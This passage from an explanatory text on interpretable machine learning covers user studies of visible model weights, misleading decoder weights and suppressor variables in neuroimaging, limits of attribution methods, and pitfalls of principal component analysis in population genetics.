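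The method measures how similar each of a patient's codes is to each group, then rescales each code's similarities so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. A code with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three groups gets 1, 0.5 and 0. A code with similarities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 gets the same values, even though it is only slightly more similar to one group than to another. The patient's value for a group is the highest that any of their codes receives. Vatiwutipong and colleagues caution that these values are neither probabilities nor measures of severity, but a doctor who sees 0.5 next to the name of a disease could easily mistake it for either.

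### When users prefer the raw data

In one of the other projects, a model looked for computers infected with malicious software that generates a long list of internet domain names and tries each one until it reaches a name that the attacker has registered. The model used features such as the number of failed lookups and how random the requested names looked. Security analysts could understand these features and see why they mattered. But Zytek and colleagues found that the relevant parts of the raw logs were more useful to the analysts, who have to look at the actual domain names to decide whether there is an attack.

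Heart-surgery clinicians, similarly, often found a patient's full pulse signal more useful than its average. In online education, however, the most useful features were abstract ones such as "participation", which combine many small measurements. The best level of detail seems to depend on what the person has to do next. But these are teams' reports on their own projects, and none describes a controlled comparison.

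### Apartment prices: what people do with visible weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a series of controlled experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, to test whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. They asked 3,800 people online to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Participants saw either only the model's prediction or its weights as well. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions matched for nearly all the apartments, so any differences between groups came from how the model was presented.

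The two-feature model was

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The model ignores the number of bedrooms, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could produce mistakes by including apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. They invented two of these apartments.

| Apartment | Model's prediction | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 1,240 sq ft | $1,680,000 | $1,700,000 |
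| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,516,000 | Invented |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1,140,000 | Invented |

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. A comparison group had no model. The later experiments changed the procedure:

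| Experiment | People | What changed | Following the model on ordinary apartments | Resisting its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | No difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | No difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No difference | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not a main question | Worse with visible weights, unless warned |

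The column on ordinary apartments compares the two-feature model whose weights are visible to the eight-feature model whose weights are hidden. The last column compares visible weights to hidden weights in general.

Seeing the weights helped people predict the model's output when there were only two. In both experiments that tested this, the group shown the two-feature model's weights made the smallest errors, and the group shown all eight weights made the largest. Many in the second group may have found the arithmetic too long. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar pattern with 1,000 participants. The more operations a model needed, the less accurately people could work out its prediction or say how it would change if the input changed slightly.

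Being able to predict the model didn't make people rely on it more. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Their own estimates stayed no closer to the model's, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. The third experiment used another measure, the *weight of advice*:

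$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. The score is 0 if the person ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. This score didn't differ significantly between those two groups either. On ordinary apartments, people did better with a model than without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

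Most surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its mistakenly high price for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms than people who couldn't. For the apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people strayed from the model's price, perhaps because that apartment wasn't unusual enough.

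Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people are too busy with the weights to notice the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, half of the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, visible weights no longer did significant harm. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The experiment used only the two-feature model, which has three numbers, so "overload" seems a strong word. People might instead have assumed that a prediction must be sound if they could see the arithmetic behind it, and the message could have countered that assumption too.

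These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, where a readable model helped people find a dangerous rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found the model's weakness by reading its weights. They saw that each additional bathroom raised the predicted price by $350,000 with everything else fixed, and designed the unusual apartments with this in mind. Visible weights helped people who were looking for errors and had time to find them, but not people trying to price one apartment, whose situation was much closer to the screeners'. The participants were laypeople working on one task, however, and professionals could behave differently.

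### Choosing features by how well people understand them

One way to avoid confusing features is to ask users about them before training the model. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a questionnaire for this, with eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

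To develop it, they had 1,440 people each rate three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. They used half of the answers to find which statements people tended to answer alike, and the other half to check the result. The statements fell into two groups, one about the feature itself, such as "I know what this feature measures", and one about its relation to the outcome, such as "I think that the feature is important for the outcome". These groups are close to Zytek and colleagues' distinction between understandable and meaningful features, which is some evidence that users make the distinction too.

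The scale measures how well people *think* they understand a feature, without checking whether they are right. Its overall score also mixes the two groups of statements. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried the scale on two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about predicting who smokes from medical measurements. In the smoking data, the feature with the worst score was hearing in the left ear. The researchers suspect that people didn't know the units. But three of the statements are about whether the feature should affect the prediction, and few people would expect hearing to indicate whether someone smokes. A low score could therefore mean that people don't know what the feature is or that they don't see why it matters.

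In this pilot study, they took the ten most predictive features in each dataset and compared a model trained on the five that people found most understandable with one trained on the five most predictive. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), collected new ratings and repeated the comparison with a slightly different selection method. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions in each of the two classes, averaged.

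| Study | Data | Model | Five most predictive | Five chosen for understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Phone customers | Decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| Pilot | Phone customers | Random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| Pilot | Smoking | Decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| Pilot | Smoking | Random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% |
| Follow-up | Phone customers | Random forest | 75.35% | 75.25% |
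| Follow-up | Smoking | Random forest | 75.40% | 75.54% |

The largest loss was 1.5 percentage points, and two of the six models improved slightly. The gain in understandability was also small. In the follow-up, the average score rose from 3.96 to 4.16 for the phone data and from 3.54 to 3.79 for the smoking data.

Both models in each row use only five features, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using so few. Rossberg and colleagues chose that number to keep the explanations short. With all 24 features of the smoking data, a random forest with nearly default settings had an average balanced accuracy of 83.1%. Keeping the explanation short therefore reduced accuracy on that dataset far more than making the features understandable did. There was no such loss on the phone data.

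The pilot's explanations also had the wording problem that the screeners encountered. People had rated features such as "contract", but the model used one-hot versions, so its explanations included phrases like "their contract category is not One year". Another explanation gave a customer's tenure as 6,487.79, which would be more than 540 years because the dataset records tenure in months. The most likely cause is a mistake in reversing the standardization. An explanation may not make sense even if people gave the original feature a high score.

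The follow-up tested the explanations on users. For smoking, the understandable set replaced two blood measurements, GTP (a liver enzyme) and creatinine, with age and weight. When 60 people chose which of two explanations they understood better, they picked the understandable set in 200 of 300 choices for the smoking data and 185 of 300 for the phone data. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The understandable set scored only 0.08 points higher for the smoking data and 1.03 points higher for the phone data, and neither difference was statistically significant. No participant had to use an explanation for a task, such as predicting the model's output or spotting a mistake, so the preference may not reflect better understanding.

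## Brain recordings: weights on meaningful inputs that mislead

Neuroscientists usually have more time than the child welfare screeners, who had a few minutes per case, and their features are easier to make sense of. Each channel in a brain recording corresponds to a known location, such as the site of an electrode on the scalp or a small block of tissue in a brain scan. Neuroscientists often train a *decoder*, a model that predicts a mental state from these channels, such as whether someone is imagining moving their left or right hand. Many decoders are linear, so researchers can draw the weights on a map of the head. A large weight then looks like evidence that activity at that location is related to the imagined movement.

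Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this inference can fail badly. A location whose activity is unrelated to the mental state can have a large weight, and a location that carries the signal can have a small one. This would matter a great deal to a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut, but it doesn't matter to a paralyzed patient who communicates through a decoder and only needs accurate predictions.

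### Two channels

Suppose that one electrode picks up a signal of interest, $s$, together with interference from the heartbeat, $d$. A second electrode picks up only the heartbeat:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A decoder can recover the signal perfectly by subtracting the second channel from the first, so the best weights are (1, −1). On a map of the head, the two electrodes would look equally important, even though the second contains no signal and a decoder that used it alone would do no better than chance.

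To find where the signal is, one can ask how strongly each channel varies together with the decoder's output. Let $s$ and $d$ be independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Channel 1 then has a variance of 2, channel 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share the heartbeat. Multiplying the weights by this covariance matrix gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

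Haufe and colleagues call the result an *activation pattern*. It correctly places the signal in channel 1 and nowhere else.

The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another of their examples, two mental states differ only in the average level of channel 1. The correlation with the mental state is 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2 fluctuates much less, so it needs a large weight to cancel the noise in channel 1. Both weights are positive, so a reader can't identify the noise-canceling channel by its sign either.

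### When the conversion works

A decoder computes signals from recordings. Haufe and colleagues contrast it with a *forward model*, which describes how signals give rise to recordings:

$$\text{decoder: } \hat{s} = W^\top x \qquad\qquad \text{forward model: } x = A\hat{s} + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ holds the channels, $\hat{s}$ the decoder's outputs, $W$ the weights, $A$ the patterns and $\varepsilon$ whatever the outputs don't account for. They prove that every linear decoder has exactly one matching forward model, with

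$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ are the covariance matrices of the channels and of the outputs. If there is only one output, $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is a single number, and the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, as in the example.

The proof assumes a linear decoder whose outputs aren't redundant, and defines $\varepsilon$ as uncorrelated with those outputs. These conditions are mild, but they guarantee only that the pattern describes what the decoder *extracts*. If the decoder above had used the weights (1, −0.5), half of the heartbeat would have remained in its output, and the pattern would have been (1.5, 0.5), wrongly implying that channel 2 contains some of the signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking how accurate a decoder is before deciding whether to interpret its pattern.

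The weights can stand in for the pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated, and channels in real brain data rarely are. Making the weights sparse doesn't fix this. A lasso penalty, like the one in the child welfare model, removes many channels, but it may keep a noise-canceling channel because that channel makes the decoder more accurate.

For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target, which a researcher could compute one channel at a time without training a decoder. The pattern is therefore informative about the brain recordings but gives rather little information about the decoder, and two decoders with very different weights can have almost the same pattern. A researcher needs the weights to see how the decoder arrives at its output and the pattern to see where the signal shows up.

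Even a correct pattern may not be enough for the surgeon. If two brain processes tend to be active together, the pattern for one will also highlight the location of the other, and the surgeon cannot determine from the recordings alone which one the patient needs.

### Simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues measured the size of the problem by simulating 100 datasets, each with 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. They put the signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right corner contained no signal but could help cancel the distractor. They trained logistic regression on each dataset and compared its weights with the true map of the signal.

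| Map | Correlation with the true signal map |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from these weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three sets of weights were consistently large in the upper right corner across datasets, so a significance test would have reinforced the error.

The true map is unknown for real recordings, but physics allows a partial check. Electrical activity from one small source in the brain spreads smoothly over the scalp, so if a map shows a real source, a single source should be able to reproduce it. Haufe and colleagues used a recording from 59 electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes in a parked car, and extracted the five components with the clearest alpha rhythm (about ten cycles per second). A single source reproduced each of the five patterns with a correlation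 between 0.96 and 0.98, and the sources lay in areas known to generate such rhythms. For the weights, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56, and the best-fitting sources all lay at the surface of the brain.

Many neuroscientists now routinely convert weights. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does so for magnetic recordings, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* does so for connections between brain regions.

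### Suppressors in medicine

An input like channel 2 is a *suppressor variable*. It is unrelated to the target, but a model can use it to cancel noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so the model has to compare each reading with what is normal for the patient's age.

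With made-up numbers, suppose that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age. A reading of 140 is then 20 points too high at age 40 and exactly normal at age 80. A good model would compute

$$\text{risk score} = \text{blood pressure} - 0.5 \times \text{age} - 100$$

The weight on age is negative, although the disease is equally common at every age. A doctor could easily conclude that aging protects against it. Worse, a doctor who checked the model the same way that exposed the asthma rule might find this weight implausible and set it to zero. The model would then rate healthy old people as sicker than healthy young ones.

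An additive model has the same problem, since its curve for age would slope downward. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues object to calling such models interpretable without saying which conclusions a reader may draw from them. They acknowledge that a simple model can make some interpretations easier, for instance by leaving fewer features to investigate.

### How attribution methods treat suppressors

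Attributions might do better than raw weights, because they take more than the weights into account. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 100 datasets of 1,000 tiny images each, with the same layout of signal and distractor as in the simulated brain data. For each method, it measured how often a pixel that carried signal got a higher importance score than one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

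LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, stayed at about 0.6 even when the classifier was almost perfect. So did permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one input's values lowers accuracy. SHAP did moderately well, and patterns came close to 1. Some methods, including permutation importance, assigned less importance to the corner with only the signal than to the corner with only the distractor.

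Wilming and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the class. In linear data like theirs, a pattern measures exactly that relation, so the patterns were almost certain to score best. The benchmark does show how far the other methods are from locating the signal, though many people read them as doing so. The numbers may not carry over to other data, and Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate.

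In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) then derived algebraically how each method treats two inputs, one informative and one a suppressor. SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and integrated gradients (which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input) all gave the suppressor some importance. So did counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero importance, including patterns, all used the correlations in the training data.

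Using those correlations isn't enough, however. Suppose the signal is 1 and the heartbeat is −2, so that channel 1 reads −1 and channel 2 reads −2. The decoder correctly outputs −1 + 2 = 1. If SHAP fills in unknown channels independently, channel 1 gets −1 and channel 2 gets +2, so the only positive credit goes to the channel that contains no signal. If SHAP accounts for the correlations, and both $s$ and $d$ follow a normal distribution, the suppressor, channel 2, still gets most of the credit, with 0.75 compared to 0.25 for channel 1.

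The reason is that channel 1 alone suggests a negative signal, and channel 2 is needed to tell that the heartbeat had pulled the reading down. Channel 2 gives no information about the signal by itself, but it is very informative once channel 1 is known. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats this as a case of *collider bias*, in which two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. According to its title, measuring importance "needs causal context", meaning knowledge of what causes what, which the model and its data may not supply.

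### Is it wrong to flag a suppressor?

Many researchers would say that these methods work correctly, because the decoder does use channel 2 and a description of the decoder should include it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the version of SHAP that ignores correlations, arguing that dropping a feature should mean intervening on the model's input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also defines a correct explanation by what influences the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Chen and colleagues call this position being "true to the model".

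The weights are the right thing to look at for an engineer who maintains the decoder. If the second electrode came loose, the output would change from $s$ to $s + d$. The engineer could not have predicted this from the pattern, which is zero at that electrode.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the opposing argument that people want explanations for purposes that require an important feature to be related to the target, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries and finding out what to change in the real world. The paper also questions what it means for a model to "use" a feature. When the heartbeat changes, both channels change together and the decoder's output stays the same. A change in channel 2 affects the output only if channel 1 doesn't change with it, which happens when equipment breaks but not when a heart beats faster.

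This matters for audits of discrimination. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using a link between sex and past hiring decisions. Or a test score in its inputs may differ between the sexes for reasons unrelated to job performance, and the model may be subtracting that difference. The attribution could look the same in both cases, but removing sex from the inputs would make the second model less fair.

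A similar ambiguity affects images with watermarks. A classifier may rely on a watermark that appears mostly on one class, and fail when it is missing. Or it may use the watermark only to cancel the disturbance that the watermark causes. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that the second classifier needn't lose accuracy on images without watermarks, and that attributions alone can't distinguish the two cases.

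Both sides seem right about their own question, and much of the disagreement would disappear if researchers stated which question they were using each importance score to answer. In a linear model, a reader can recognize a suppressor by its large weight and near-zero pattern value. Wilming and colleagues suggest something similar for other models in their 2021 paper: keeping only features that an attribution method flags *and* that a statistical test relates to the target.

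Researchers have also extended patterns beyond linear models. PatternGAM does this for additive models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does so for non-linear models in general. According to Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, who helped develop this line of work, such methods have done better on benchmarks with non-linear data, and they avoid flagging suppressors under well-defined conditions. But in non-linear data, testing one feature at a time can miss features that are informative only in combination. If a target is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip is related to the target by itself, although together they determine it. A strict rule that important features must be individually related to the target would exclude both.

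### Shuffling correlated inputs

Permutation importance has another weakness when inputs are correlated. Shuffling the ages in the wage survey, for example, would create 20-year-olds with 12 years of schooling and 40 years of experience. No such person exists, so the training data has no examples showing what the model should predict for them. A linear model extends its straight line to these cases, but a flexible model could output almost anything, and its importance scores would partly reflect those arbitrary predictions.

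Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that measuring importance properly requires fitting at least one more model. For a linear model fitted by least squares, they prove that shuffling a feature increases the squared error, on average, by twice its squared weight times its variance. This increase doesn't depend on the correlations between features, so permutation importance only restates the weight in other units. Removing the feature and fitting a new model increases the error only through the part of the feature that the others can't predict. In the wage survey, schooling and experience almost determine age, so that part is close to zero. Shuffling would rank age among the most important features, but refitting would show that the model predicts about as well without it.

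The two-channel decoder shows that neither approach solves the suppressor problem. The table lists how much each change adds to the decoder's average squared error, which starts at zero. The row on plausible values assumes normal distributions.

| Change to the decoder | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the channel's weight to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Shuffle the channel | 4 | 2 |
| Shuffle it only among values plausible given the other channel | 2 | 1 |
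| Remove the channel and refit | 1 | 0.5 |

Channel 2 gets half the importance of channel 1 in every row. The decoder is less accurate without it, so it will count as important in any score based on lost accuracy. Popular "faithfulness" tests of attribution methods also measure lost accuracy. They remove the features that a method ranks highly and check whether accuracy falls, so a method scores better if it flags suppressors.

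In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli, Rudin and colleagues (2026) propose three replacements for ordinary shuffling. One of them, conditional model reliance, follows the idea in the third row of the table. Another uses "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations between them. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate the impossible cases, which makes the scores more trustworthy measures of what the model relies on. Readers would still need other evidence to know *why* the model relies on a feature.

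### A limit on attributions for flexible models

Suppressors and impossible cases both come from correlated inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a different kind of limit, which applies to methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

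An example with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose two models predict the risk of a side effect from the dose of a drug, and there are four possible doses, all equally common.

| Dose | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 10% | 10% |
| 2 mg | 20% | 40% |
| 3 mg | 30% | 30% |
| 4 mg | 40% | 20% |

The average risk is 25% in both models. For a patient on 3 mg, both predict 30%, so completeness requires the attribution for dose to be +5 points in both. But a higher dose would raise this patient's predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B. Someone who sees only the "+5" therefore can't tell which way to change the dose.

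The theorems show only that these methods can fail, and they depend on the assumption about rich models. If the reader knew that risk had to be a straight line in the dose, they could rule out model B, and +5 at an above-average dose would mean that risk rises with dose. Simple models have this advantage even though their weights can mislead in the ways described above.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then, where possible, running the model repeatedly to find out. They show that this can work better than complex attribution methods for tasks such as finding spurious features or advising people how to get a different decision. In the example, entering 4 mg into each model shows what that model predicts at that dose, though the patient's actual risk could differ.

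## Genetic ancestry: reading meaning into principal components

Each input in a genetic dataset has a clear meaning, but there are far too many to read one by one. A typical dataset covers hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. For each position, it records whether a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a particular variant. A single position gives almost no information about where someone's ancestors lived, so geneticists combine all the positions into a few principal components, plot each person along the first two, and look for patterns that reflect ancestry.

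*A probabilistic approach to visualize the effect of missing data on PCA*, a paper on ancient DNA, calls principal component analysis (PCA) the most widely used method for condensing such data. According to *Ancestry*, PCA is also a common way to turn "ancestry" into a measurement. But PCA selects components only by how much variance they capture, whether or not they track ancestry.

### Computing the components

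The analysis starts by standardizing the features, or at least subtracting their averages. It then finds the weighted sum of the features that varies most from case to case. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give more variance. This sum is the first component, and its weights are called loadings. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. The loadings are eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix, and the components' variances are its eigenvalues. Analysts usually keep only the first few components.

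Suppose that two standardized features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have a correlation of 0.8. Their components are

$$z_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8, and the second has a variance of (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2. Now let the target be twice the first feature. In terms of the components, that is

$$y = 2x_1 = \sqrt{2}\,z_1 + \sqrt{2}\,z_2$$

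An analyst who keeps only the first component gets the model $\sqrt{2}\,z_1$, which accounts for 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 of the target's variance of 4, or 90%. But in terms of the original features, this model is $x_1 + x_2$, so both features seem to matter equally, even though the second has no effect on the target.

Adding the second component back would fix this, because $\sqrt{2}\,z_2$ equals $x_1 - x_2$, and adding that to $x_1 + x_2$ gives $2x_1$. If an analyst keeps every component, PCA only rotates the axes and loses no information, so the false impression comes entirely from dropping $z_2$.

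The loss can be much larger than 10%, because PCA doesn't use the target. If the target were $x_1 - x_2$, the first component would explain none of it. The two-channel brain decoder falls between these cases. Its channels have a total variance of 3, and the first component accounts for 87% of it, mostly because both channels pick up the heartbeat. But that component explains only 28% of the variance of the signal the decoder is meant to recover.

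### Maps that looked like migrations

From the late 1970s, the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues drew maps that colored each region by its value on a principal component. The maps had smooth gradients and waves, which the team read as traces of ancient migrations, such as the spread of farming into Europe.

A small example shows why this is risky. Suppose three villages stand in a row, and people sometimes marry into the next village but never move further. The villages are equally diverse, and neighboring villages are more similar to each other than the two end villages are. These assumptions alone fix the components, up to scale and sign:

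| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second component | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Even without a migration, a map of the first component would show a smooth gradient from west to east, as if a population had spread along the row, and a map of the second would show a wave. Plotting one component against the other would arrange the villages in a U, which statisticians call the horseshoe effect.

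Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, simulated a longer row of 100 sites that exchanged migrants only with their neighbors. The components were again waves, each oscillating faster than the one before.

*Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts the dispute over the European maps. In 2008, Novembre and Stephens showed that gradients like Cavalli-Sforza's can arise without any expansion, when people tend to have children with others who live nearby. François and colleagues then simulated farmers expanding across Europe and interbreeding to varying degrees with the hunter-gatherers already there. The gradients often ran perpendicular to the direction the farmers had moved.

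The likely reason is allele surfing. Only a few people live at the front of an expansion, so a variant can become common there by chance and spread as the front advances. Different variants become common in different sectors of the front, so the largest genetic differences are between sectors, perpendicular to the direction of travel. Even when a migration does produce a gradient, a reader who assumes the gradient follows the route could therefore be wrong by 90 degrees.

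Migrants brought farming to Europe. *Race, genetics and pseudoscience* (2019) describes most European genomes as a mixture of at least three groups, one of which came from the Near East as farming spread. Cavalli-Sforza's maps were compatible with that history but also with others, so they couldn't establish it.

### What the components do measure

Any two people's copies of the same piece of DNA trace back to a common ancestor, and the time back to that ancestor is called the *coalescence time*. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, derived people's expected positions on the components from the average coalescence times between pairs of people. The components therefore have a definite meaning, though a more abstract one than "ancestry from region X".

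When the data come from two populations, the distance between them along the first principal component depends on how much further back people from different populations share an ancestor than people from the same population do. The first component's share of the variance equals $F_{ST}$, a standard measure of how much genetic variation lies between populations.

The derivation also shows that two histories with the same average times to a shared ancestor give the same expected plot, so a plot can't distinguish between them. Suppose that two people from the same population share an ancestor 20,000 generations back on average, and two people from different populations 24,000 generations back. The populations might have split 4,000 generations ago and had no contact since, or they might never have separated and have always exchanged a few migrants.

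McVean found that sample sizes also affect where populations appear on the plot. PCA centers the data, so the positions of everyone in the sample average to zero. If 80 people come from population A and 20 from population B, then B's average position must be four times as far from the center as A's, whatever the populations' histories. In another example, nine populations lie on a square grid and exchange migrants with their neighbors. Equal samples reproduce the grid on the plot, while unequal samples distort it. McVean thought the only way to avoid this problem was to sample the populations more equally.

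### The disputed origin of black

*Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (Elhaik, 2022) extends the sampling problem into a much broader criticism of PCA. Its demonstration treats colors as populations, each described by its amounts of red, green and blue. Red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1) and black is (0, 0, 0). Black is 1 away from each of the other three colors, which are 1.41 from one another.

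With equal numbers of each color, the covariance matrix is

$$\frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the components have variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0625. The first two hold 0.5 of the total 0.5625, or 89% (Elhaik gives 88%). The third is the sum of red, green and blue divided by $\sqrt{3}$, which amounts to brightness. An ordinary plot leaves it out.

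Removing brightness shrinks the distance from black to each color from 1 to $\sqrt{1 - 1/3} = 0.82$ and leaves the distances among the three colors unchanged. It also puts black exactly in the middle of the triangle they form, where a geneticist used to reading such plots would mistake it for an equal mixture of red, green and blue. That mixture would be gray, which differs from black only in brightness. Brightness is the component with the least variance, yet it is the only one that separates black from the three colors as a group.

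Elhaik then tells a mock history in which rival research groups argue about where black came from, each using its own samples. The table gives the distances on the two-component plot for five of those sampling schemes. The true distance is 1 in every case.

| Samples of red, green, blue, black | Black to red | Black to green | Black to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 200 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
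| 10, 10, 5, 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 10, 200, 50, 200 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 300, 200, 300, 300 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 1,000, 2,000, 300, 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

Removing five of the ten blue samples makes black look almost identical to blue. A color with few samples adds little to the total variance, so the difference between that color and black lies mostly along the component that the plot omits. The last row shows that thousands of samples don't help if they are unbalanced.

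Elhaik did the same with human genomes. Plots of Africans, Europeans and East Asians usually put the three groups at the corners of a triangle. With 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, the East Asians appeared to be a mixture of the other three groups. With 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians instead, the Europeans fell on a line between Africans and East Asians.

### How far does the criticism reach?

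Elhaik concludes that PCA is unsuitable for genetic investigations and that between 32,000 and 216,000 studies need re-evaluation. That range is the same as Elhaik's estimate of how many genetics papers had used PCA plots by April 2022, so it doesn't show how many of those papers drew a wrong conclusion, or drew any conclusion that depended on the plot.

The test with equal samples also seems too strict. No two-dimensional plot can place three points 1.41 apart and a fourth at a distance of 1 from each of them, as Elhaik acknowledges. In *Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, a reply posted as computer code, dshriner reworks the color example and separates two steps that Elhaik's figure combines: computing the components and leaving one out. Computing the components only removes the correlations between the coordinates, and every distance is still correct when all three components are kept.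 Leaving one out causes the distortion, just as it did with the two correlated features.

The results with unequal samples are more damaging because geneticists really did use the positions of clusters to infer who descends from whom, and these results undermine that inference. But McVean had explained this weakness thirteen years earlier without rejecting principal component analysis, and had also described a much more reliable use for it.

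Suppose a person's ancestors came from two known populations. One computes the first component from those two populations alone and then places the person on it. If the populations are at $a$ and $b$ and the person is at $z$, the share of the person's ancestry that comes from the first population is

$$\frac{z - b}{a - b}$$

If two source populations sit at 10 and 0 on a principal component, someone at 8 has 80% of their ancestry from the population at 10. Unequal sample sizes move the center of the plot but don't change this ratio. McVean applied the method to 20 African Americans, using Yoruba people from Nigeria and people of European descent from Utah as stand-ins for the source populations. Most of the estimates were between 70% and 90% African ancestry. Estimates for single chromosomes varied far more, and some chromosomes looked almost entirely European or almost entirely African.

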